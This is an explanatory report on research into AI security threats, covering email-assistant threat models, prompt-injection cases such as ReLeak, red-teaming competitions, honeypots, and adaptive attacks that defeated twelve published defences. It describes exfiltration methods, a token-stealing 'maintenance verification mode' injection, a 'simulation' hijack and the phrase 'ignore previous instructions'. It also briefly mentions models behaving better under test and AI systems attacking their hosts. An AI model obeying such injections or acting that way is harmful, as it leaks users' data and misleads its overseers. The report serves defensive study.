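# Research Priorities for Finding and Countering New Threats to AI Systems

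## What is a threat to an AI system?

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence (AI) systems against people who deliberately try to manipulate, corrupt, steal or disable them. Most current AI systems use machine learning. Developers use a training process, rather than hand-written rules, to adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Language models, which produce text and power chatbots, are trained this way. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and of defences against them.

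### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security, and a case from December 2026 illustrates it. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's emails, chats and files, leak private data. The attacker only has to send an email containing hidden instructions, and the target doesn't have to open it. When the target asks Copilot for something and Copilot retrieves the email, the instructions make Copilot send data to the attacker's server through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had closed all three routes by 15 November, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no attacks on real victims.

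*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, a person or the nation through unauthorised access to information, through its disclosure, alteration or destruction, or through denial of service. The threat to companies using Copilot existed before anyone wrote a malicious email, because outsiders wanted the companies' data and Copilot handled both that data and outsiders' emails.

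A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the harm possible. Here, the assistant acted on text in a stranger's message and had a way to send data out. An attack is an attempt to exploit the weakness. NIST's online glossary defines *attack* both as "the realization of some specific threat" and as an attempt to gain access to a system or compromise it. Only the second definition would include a failed attempt, such as an email that Copilot ignored. AI researchers need the second definition because they usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions.

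Nelson and colleagues define an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates or is about to violate a law or security policy. No one is known to have suffered such an incident through ReLeak. Yet Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered the finding under a headline about a "campaign" to steal data from victims, which makes a researcher's demonstration sound like an ongoing crime.

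A mitigation is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or limits the damage. Microsoft's patches are one example, and a setting that kept outside mail away from the assistant would be another. Defenders usually have several places to intervene, because an attack on an email agent succeeds only if every step in a sequence occurs. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) bases its detection method on this fact. ReLeak needed the email to arrive, Copilot to retrieve it, the model to follow its instructions, and an open route for sending data out.

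### A threat model for an email assistant

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know, and what they can reach and do. Researchers organise these details differently: *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) uses three headings (knowledge, capabilities and goal), while *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate against machine-learning systems, uses seven. The limits a threat model places on the attacker matter more than the choice of headings. Without limits, nobody can judge a defence, since an attacker who can do anything always wins.

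*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) and *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) all study email assistants and set similar limits, which together form a small threat model.

| Part | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger who can send email from anywhere |
| Goal | To obtain private information, or to make the assistant send or delete messages |
| Knowledge | The victim's address and published attack techniques; nothing about the model's weights or the assistant's internal design |
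| Access | The victim's inbox, as a sender only; no password, device or mail server |
| Ability | To choose the displayed sender name, subject and body of a message; not to pose as the user or alter mail from real contacts |

The threat also depends on what the user allows the assistant to do. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* points out that the damage cannot exceed the permissions the user has granted, so an assistant that can only search and summarise might mislead its owner but could not forward the owner's mail. *Trojan Hippo Bench* separates the tools that read the inbox, which let the attacker's text in, from those that send, reply or forward, which let data out. It counts an attack as successful only if the assistant sends the attacker an email containing all the personal information in the user's message.

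Changing a line in the table would change the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or none "black-box". The stranger with an email account is close to a black-box attacker. Researchers study white-box attackers anyway, because a defence that holds against the worst case should hold against weaker opponents. They give less attention to what an attack costs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* observes that research tends to treat knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent, and argues that analysts should also weigh cost. Doing so would considerably change the analysis of the email assistant, since sending another email costs almost nothing.

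### Attacks through the life of a model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results (an integrity violation), or extract private information. For generative AI, they add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. They mainly divide the life cycle into training and deployment, but dividing it into five stages makes it easier to see where an attacker can get in.

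Threats can begin at data collection, the first stage, because developers gather much of their training data from the open web. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters some of this data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some datasets consist of a list of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from them, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

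During training, an attacker may try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoor can come from poisoned examples, altered training code, or a ready-made model that a developer downloads and adapts. Researchers have built backdoors that survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training.

A finished model is stored as a set of files, and a thief who copies the weights has the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, so anyone who uses their taxonomy as a checklist has to add them. They do describe a subtler danger at this stage, which arises because developers often round the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. An attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but turns harmful after the rounding.

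Once a model is deployed, anyone who can query it can try to attack it. An attacker can make a classifier err with a slightly altered input, called an adversarial example, or get a language model past its restrictions with a prompt called a jailbreak. With enough queries, an attacker can also infer whether a given person's record was in the training data, or copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called model extraction.

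An attacker doesn't have to talk to a language model directly if the model works with tools and outside documents. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. This works because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. A malicious email could spread like a computer worm if it contained instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book.

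Different organisations often control different stages. *SoK* distinguishes eight parties, including data owners and providers, code and model suppliers, the company that runs the service, and its clients. A firm that deploys a model may have no way to check what happened two or three suppliers earlier.

### How a weak model differs from a faulty program

A programmer can usually fix a security bug in a conventional program by finding and correcting the faulty lines and shipping an update. Older definitions of vulnerability were written for such bugs. One of the many definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers only an error, flaw or mistake in computer software. A wider definition, which suits AI better, comes from CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws. Its *Vulnerability* page defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows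 someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

A learned model can meet that definition even if its code has no mistakes. Its tendency to follow an instruction in a stranger's email is spread across its weights, so there is no line of code for a programmer to correct. Outsiders also cannot inspect weights the way they can often audit open-source software.

Whether an attack succeeds is also a matter of probability. The same injected email may work once and fail the next time, because most language models choose their words partly at random and because the surrounding text changes. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 per cent for a hundred emails and more than 99 per cent for five hundred. The true figures would be lower because similar emails tend to fail together.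 Even so, a success rate that looks small in a test can be enough for an attacker who sends emails in bulk.

Repair is uncertain for the same reasons. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, then observe that known attacks succeed less often, but that is little evidence about attacks nobody has tried. Vassilev and colleagues write that most mitigations have gained acceptance because they appear to work in practice, without a proof of security. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

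Copilot's recent history is what one would expect if each patch closed one route of attack but left the model's underlying tendency in place. ReLeak came about a year after a similar attack called EchoLeak. In between, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported a flaw that needed one click from the victim, and in August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* described another, since patched, that used malicious links and tampered with the assistant's memory. These attacks took different routes, so the series does not prove that any one repair failed.

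### From fooled classifiers to stolen weights

The first poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues record, from 2006 and 2008, targeted software that recognised computer worms and spam. Much of the research later shifted to images. Small changes to a picture could make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and many researchers took up the question of why this worked. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) related such attacks to the classical goals of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and added privacy. In the same phase of research, speakers at a National Academies workshop asked for better evaluation of defences, harder computer-vision problems, and an answer to the question "What is an adversarial example?"

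Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society a similar question and got very different answers. Respondents wanted tamper-resistant hardware for model weights, confidential computing (running software inside protected hardware so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data in use), permission systems for agents, and a national policy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The older problems remain open, but models have since become worth stealing and able to act.

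AI safety and AI security are neighbouring fields, and people often use the names interchangeably. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. It compares the difference to protecting a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage, but an enemy who alters the message can compute a new checksum. Stopping the enemy takes cryptography and a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may be well guarded against intruders but harm patients through bias in its training. Either kind of failure can also cause the other, as when a hacker crashes the car.

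The distinction between safety and security is useful, though not everyone observes it. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, as Lin and colleagues note. AI agents make the distinction harder to apply. Gekker and colleagues list "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system acts against the infrastructure that hosts it, as a research priority. Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are hackers, criminals, states and insiders, all of them human. When an agent attacks its host without anyone's instruction, the cause is a safety failure, but the engineers who must contain it face much the same job as they would with an intruder.

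### Why new threats keep appearing

An emerging threat is an attack that someone has shown to be possible, or that defenders have seen only rarely, and for which they have no established response. New threats to AI systems appear steadily, partly because the systems' abilities grow. For example, some jailbreaks write a forbidden request in a code such as Base64, a standard way of representing data as plain characters. This works only on a model that can read the code but whose safety training did not cover it, so any new ability that safety training does not cover could give attackers another method. Larger models are also more likely to reproduce their training data exactly, and attacks that combine images and text have succeeded against models that accept both.

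New connections matter at least as much. Giving an assistant a mailbox, a browser and a memory adds places where hostile text can enter and ways for data to leave. Connections that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. ReLeak depended on the combination of reading a stranger's email, reaching confidential files and contacting an outside server.

Attacks are also getting easier to carry out. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated methods in which one model writes attacks on a second and a third judges the results, so no human has to refine the attempts. Attack texts developed on a freely downloadable model often work on commercial models too. Public tools for poisoning images were built to help artists protect their work, but people can use them for other purposes. Defenders can also automate their testing, and testing before release can make a successful attack require more resources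 than many attackers will commit. But these tests cover only the attacks known at the time, and their results can become outdated when the model changes or someone discovers a new technique.

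## How are new threats found before they do harm?

Defenders can look for new threats by attacking their own systems or by watching for other people's attacks. Testers may discover a weakness before anyone exploits it, but they can't tell whether a criminal would try to use it. Defenders can learn that by watching real attackers, though usually only after the first attempts have begun.

### Researchers, red teams and competitions

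Academic researchers usually start with a suspicion about how models fail and build an attack to test it. They can spend months on one weakness, and they publish their methods for others to check. Researchers discovered adversarial examples this way. But they often study a model by itself, so they can miss weaknesses that appear only when a company connects the model to mailboxes, tools and customer data. Publishing also carries a risk, because attackers can read the papers too.

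Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) notes that human testers are creative and try inputs that real users are likely to provide. But they are expensive, and a small team may keep using the methods it knows.

A public competition draws on many more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included an assistant checking a user's email and a coding agent reviewing a proposed change. In each, participants could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as a message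 or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempted attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The prize money came to less than five dollars per successful attack, not counting the organisers' time and computing.

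The results also suggest that testers who want widely applicable findings should attack the most resistant model available. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time when the organisers retried them, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. However, the sample included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5.

Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a stranger would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. They did not test attacks that unfold over several turns.

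Success rates from different competitions are hard to compare directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier challenge in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. It gives an average success rate of 27.1 per cent for indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third party, and 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. These averages are far higher than the 2026 figures, but the share of all attempts that succeeded was similar, at 3.4 per cent (about 62,000 successes) compared with 3.2 per cent in 2026. The published averages must therefore have been calculated differently.

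A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses in a product. The company pays mainly for results, and the testers attack the system that customers use. But they look hardest where the rewards are, and someone has to sort the useful reports from the rest.

### Automated search

An automated attacker can try far more prompts than a person can. In the basic setup, one model writes attacks and an evaluator judges them. Developers can also train the attacking model on those judgments so that it produces more attacks like the successful ones, as *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes. The search can find only attacks that the evaluator recognises. For example, if the evaluator looks for forbidden content, the attacking model gets no reward for making an agent delete a file.

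*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes that an agent should run the whole process while a person sets the strategy. It cites a 2025 analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. If participants chose their own methods, part of that difference may reflect the skill of people who can write attack programs. The paper also cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges. The leading models of 2025 solved up to 61 per cent of them, and on difficult tasks were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. Such challenges are known to have a solution, but a live product may have no weakness to find, so a failed search could mean either that the product is secure or that the search was inadequate.

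### Monitoring, scans and decoys

A company that runs a model for others can search its records for suspicious accounts, repeated prompts and odd tool use, and may find attacks that no tester thought of. This work is never finished. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem that one solves before moving on. Customers lose some privacy when the company monitors their use, and the company can't monitor models that people run on their own machines.

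Finding a rare attack in ordinary traffic is laborious. Programmers share code on GitHub and increasingly use AI agents to handle incoming messages there. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on the site for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They used two language models to narrow 4.9 million items with hidden text to 13,141, then removed text that came from projects' own templates and read the remaining 5,251 one by one.

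The reviewers confirmed 43 attacks. The second model had labelled 1,019 of the items as attacks, but only 32 of those were real, and it had put the other 11 real attacks in another category. A defender relying on that label alone would have faced about 30 false alarms for every real attack and missed a quarter of the attacks the reviewers found.

Searching for known phrases takes less work and can measure how far a known technique has spread, but it would miss a new technique with new wording. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses using 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Google also scanned stored web pages for known patterns, then used a model and human reviewers to remove errors, according to SecurityWeek. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar phrase list on GitHub, 116 of the 123 candidates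 they reviewed were false positives, many of them coincidences or discussions of prompt injection.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake system that has no legitimate users, so every visit to it is suspicious. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models. In 84 days they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79 per cent of the requests were only checks of which models or software version the machine had. Others were attempts to read cloud passwords, plant cryptocurrency-mining code or fetch models that had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

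These decoys were cheap to run because they had no real model behind them, but that also meant they could not show what an intruder would do after getting in. They could not observe data poisoning either. About 65 per cent of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a defender with a single decoy would miss many visitors. Attackers may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19 per cent without the list.

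### Forecasting from new abilities

Forecasters ask what an attacker could do with an ability or connection that a system is about to gain. This method takes few resources and can give the earliest warning, but it depends on someone imagining the right attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for better threat models of how attackers might use AI. It also recommends fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release, though in the context of harm to users.

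Some software projects coordinate their own agents through hidden notes in public discussions, and the rate of such notes rose fivefold between June and September 2026. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval, readiness to merge a change, or a skipped check. They expect attackers to forge these notes first, because anyone who can comment could type the same words. The researchers had not seen an attacker copy a project's real format, and they did not examine whether the agents check who wrote a note. Others can test the forecast by repeating the search in a year.

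### Do real attackers use what researchers find?

A gradient here measures how each small change to an input would alter a model's output, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues criticized the field in the title of a 2023 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Apruzzese and colleagues hold that economics drives security and that researchers who overlook it may design unrealistic solutions.

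Appel's literature review collects similar criticisms from other groups. Researchers studied models in isolation, while companies used them as parts of larger systems. Most attack research concerned inputs that fool a finished model, but practitioners worried more about poisoning and theft. Few researchers looked at weaknesses that arise after deployment.

Tests and real attacks now aim at more similar targets. The 2026 competition tested agents with tools, and the GitHub attackers went after the same kind of system. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have learned by reading the project's files. Nineteen tried to steal passwords or other secrets. One told Google's agent for spotting duplicate bug reports to enter a "maintenance verification mode" and copy out its access token.

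The methods have converged too, partly because a language model accepts attacks in plain language. Real attackers still choose the simpler versions. All 43 used an ordinary HTML comment, a note in a page's source that browsers don't display. Researchers have often demonstrated instructions written in invisible characters, but when Nakibly and Babo searched the project descriptions of two million popular repositories, they found only one aimed at an agent, an instruction to praise a contributor. Google's researchers, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks and didn't use the advanced strategies in recent papers.

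Real attacks also seem to work less often than laboratory ones. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Eight worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, and none worked on the other four. Khodayari and colleagues tried injections from the web on 13 models. At most 8 per cent worked when a small model received the page as plain text, and about 1 per cent or fewer worked when the format preserved the page's structure. By contrast, Nakibly and Babo cite a laboratory study in which poisoned instruction files hijacked coding tools up to 84 per cent of the time. These studies used different models and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

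It is also unclear whether attacks are increasing. Google reported a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but the monthly count on GitHub fell from 15 in June 2026 to 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months. One account was responsible for 11 of the 15 in June. Incident databases don't show whether attacks are increasing either. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis that counted 500 attacks and another that counted 89 real-world attack scenarios, and warns that many attacks go unreported. Public scans miss attacks in private mailboxes, where a skilled attacker may prefer to work.

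Some recorded attackers may be researchers. Six of the GitHub attacks sent data to services that security testers favour, and several targeted projects with bug bounties. Victims can't tell a researcher from a malicious attacker, since those services can also receive real secrets.

### Which demonstrated attacks will spread?

Cost, skill, reward and the number of exposed systems affect whether anyone will use a demonstrated attack. Suppose an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to try on each of *n* targets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each success yields *v*, the expected profit is *n*(*pv* − *c*) − *F*. More targets help the attacker only if *pv* is greater than *c*. Bulk email can meet that condition even at a very low success rate.

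Attacks take much less work to develop once someone publishes text that others can copy. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections on the web, although some site owners had repeated one text across more than a thousand pages. In the 2026 competition, 63 nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A technique that needs so little adaptation is a stronger warning than one that an attacker must rebuild for each target.

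The value of the targets helps explain why 19 of the 43 GitHub attacks targeted projects of six large technology organisations. An access token for widely used software is valuable enough to justify studying one agent's instructions. For self-hosted models, the number of exposed systems matters more than the value of each one. Elzer and colleagues cite a count of 152,137 Ollama services that were reachable from the internet at some point during 362 days, and attackers can search for these automatically.

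The calculation leaves out attackers who don't need a profit. One person hid a request in a feature suggestion for a small Discord game, asking the coding agent to secretly award them a million points. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attack texts were still online and unchanged, so an attack that failed on one agent could succeed later if the project switched to a weaker model. Researchers could test the four signs by scoring each newly published attack on them and checking a year later which attacks criminals had adopted.

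### What a red-teaming specification would fix

A company can say that a red team has tested it whether it hired two people for a week or gave experts months of inside access. Gekker and colleagues propose specifications to make such claims comparable. They focus mainly on AI developers whose model weights and research secrets foreign states might want.

| Element | Proposal from Gekker and colleagues | Still open |
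|---|---|---|
| Attacker strength | Separate requirements for persistent non-state groups up to highly resourced states | How to imitate a state, which no commercial service can fully do |
| Access | For the strongest attacker: insider credentials, network entry as if through an unknown flaw, entry to buildings, full knowledge of the system | How to share such sensitive information safely |
| Time | A stated duration, team size, budget and number of person-years | The actual amounts |
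| Stopping rule | None beyond the duration | When a team has searched hard enough |
| Reporting and repair | Deadlines by severity, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, then a retest | Who enforces the deadlines |

The specification would also list permitted tactics. Gekker and colleagues want teams to be able to run malicious code, deceive staff and test physical security, sometimes without the security team's knowledge. Otherwise a company could forbid the methods most likely to succeed and still claim a clean result. They also want payment to reward thorough searching. The paper discloses that some of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could gain from such a standard. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine the proposed amounts of work closely, but it doesn't make vague test reports any less of a problem.

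The missing stopping rule is the hardest part to supply. In the 2026 competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so a rule based on successful attacks would never have ended the test. A better rule might end the test when new distinct weaknesses become rare, but the organisers would first have to define a distinct weakness. The 63 simulation attacks could count as one flaw in how models follow instructions, or as 21 flaws in 21 scenarios.

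### Estimating what testing has missed

A test in which every attack fails still supports a limited conclusion. Four models obeyed none of the 43 GitHub attacks. If those attacks were a random sample and their outcomes were independent, the true success rate against each model could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit applies only to attacks of the same kind.

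Testers could estimate how many weaknesses they have missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses, a second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all of them, and the total is about 60. Together the teams found 50, so about 10 remain unknown.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. But both teams would probably find the easy weaknesses and use the same published techniques, so their findings would overlap too much and the estimate of missed weaknesses would be too low. Using teams with different training, or comparing people with automated attackers, might reduce this error. Researchers could measure the reduction by planting known flaws in a test system and counting how many each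 team missed.

Other questions concern whether the tests measure the right thing. Gekker and colleagues ask for studies of whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for adversarial tests of several agents working together, and for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. If a model behaved better under test, its developers would underestimate the danger, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

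## Why do defences against manipulated inputs fail, and what research could change that?

Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections all manipulate a working model through its input. Many defences against them have stopped the attacks their designers tried but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Training against the worst allowed change

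The mathematics is clearest for adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats robust training as two problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is the correct answer for it. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) to the input, chosen from a set of allowed changes S. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. E is the average of these worst losses over the inputs the model is likely to receive. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for the weights that keep this average as low as possible.

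Nobody can try every allowed change to an input, so adversarial training estimates the worst one. It calculates how small changes to the input affect the loss, changes the input over several steps to raise the loss, and then adjusts the model's weights to lower it again. Ordinary training takes much less compute because it skips the search for a bad input.

The result also depends on S. For pictures, researchers often let each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which a person would hardly notice. A real attacker could make other changes, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. But a model that fails this limited test is not robust, so the limit gives researchers a fair way to compare methods. Even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after more than a decade of research. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often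 reduce the accuracy of a classifier that outperforms people to that of random guessing.

### Why language models are harder to defend

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Most of the symbols in the formula lose their clear meaning. A request to a chatbot has no single correct answer y, and no agreed loss L measures how harmful a reply is, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can also get a nearly perfect score while missing the attacks the judge misses.

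Defining the set S is an even bigger problem. A picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat, but someone who writes to an email assistant composes the whole message, so there is no original text to stay close to. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful paragraph and it does, the reply contains harmful text, but the user learns nothing new from it.

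Searching for the worst input is also harder with text than with images. A program can adjust a pixel gradually, but it has to swap one word for another, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people still found better attacks than programs did.

They also consider the reply that researchers are finally working on the real problem instead of a toy one. Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model should never give instructions for explosives, whatever the context. But that rule is hard to define, because a user can divide a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions.

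Prompt injection is often easier to evaluate than jailbreaking because the attacker tends to want a specific action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether it happened. This gives researchers a usable measure of loss, although the attacker can still write anything. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend studying small, formally defined problems, even if solving them wouldn't make a product secure.

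### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adjust their methods to each one. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with little computing time.

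In the new attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, measured how close it came to the goal, and used the most promising versions to write the next batch. One program calculated which words to change, another trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and a third had a model rewrite the best attempts so far. More than 500 people also tried to beat some of the defences in an online competition.

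| Type of defence | Intended effect | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Keep the model's attention on the user's task, or discourage harmful replies | Above 95% for the first two; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Teach the model to resist similar attacks | 100%, 100% and 96% |
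| Detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Flag hostile text before or after the model handles it | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Reveal an injection through a test the attacker doesn't know about | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for Data Sentinel; 95% for MELON |

Several of the earlier figures came from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks with attacks planted in the material the agents read. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Many of the new attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so a defence that reminds the model of the user's task does little against them.

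The search program beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge. On a subset of scenarios that both the program and human competitors attempted, the program succeeded in 69 per cent, while the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These percentages don't predict what would happen to an ordinary product. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, access to the detector's own confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort it took. The real attackers on GitHub, by contrast, used simple hidden comments and mostly failed. The study does discredit the earlier evidence, because a near-zero result on a fixed list showed almost nothing about how a defence would do against a determined attacker.

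### Have newer models solved the problem?

Leading models now resist most of the older attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested in 2026. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

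*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that most successful attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, were adaptive, meaning that a program revised its attempts. Attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judging models agreed.

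*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the hardest recent test of prompt injection. It used 16 copies of an attacking model, working in eight teams. The copies shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session through an agent, and the attacker tries to make the agent also record blood-pressure readings.

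The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attack failed.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
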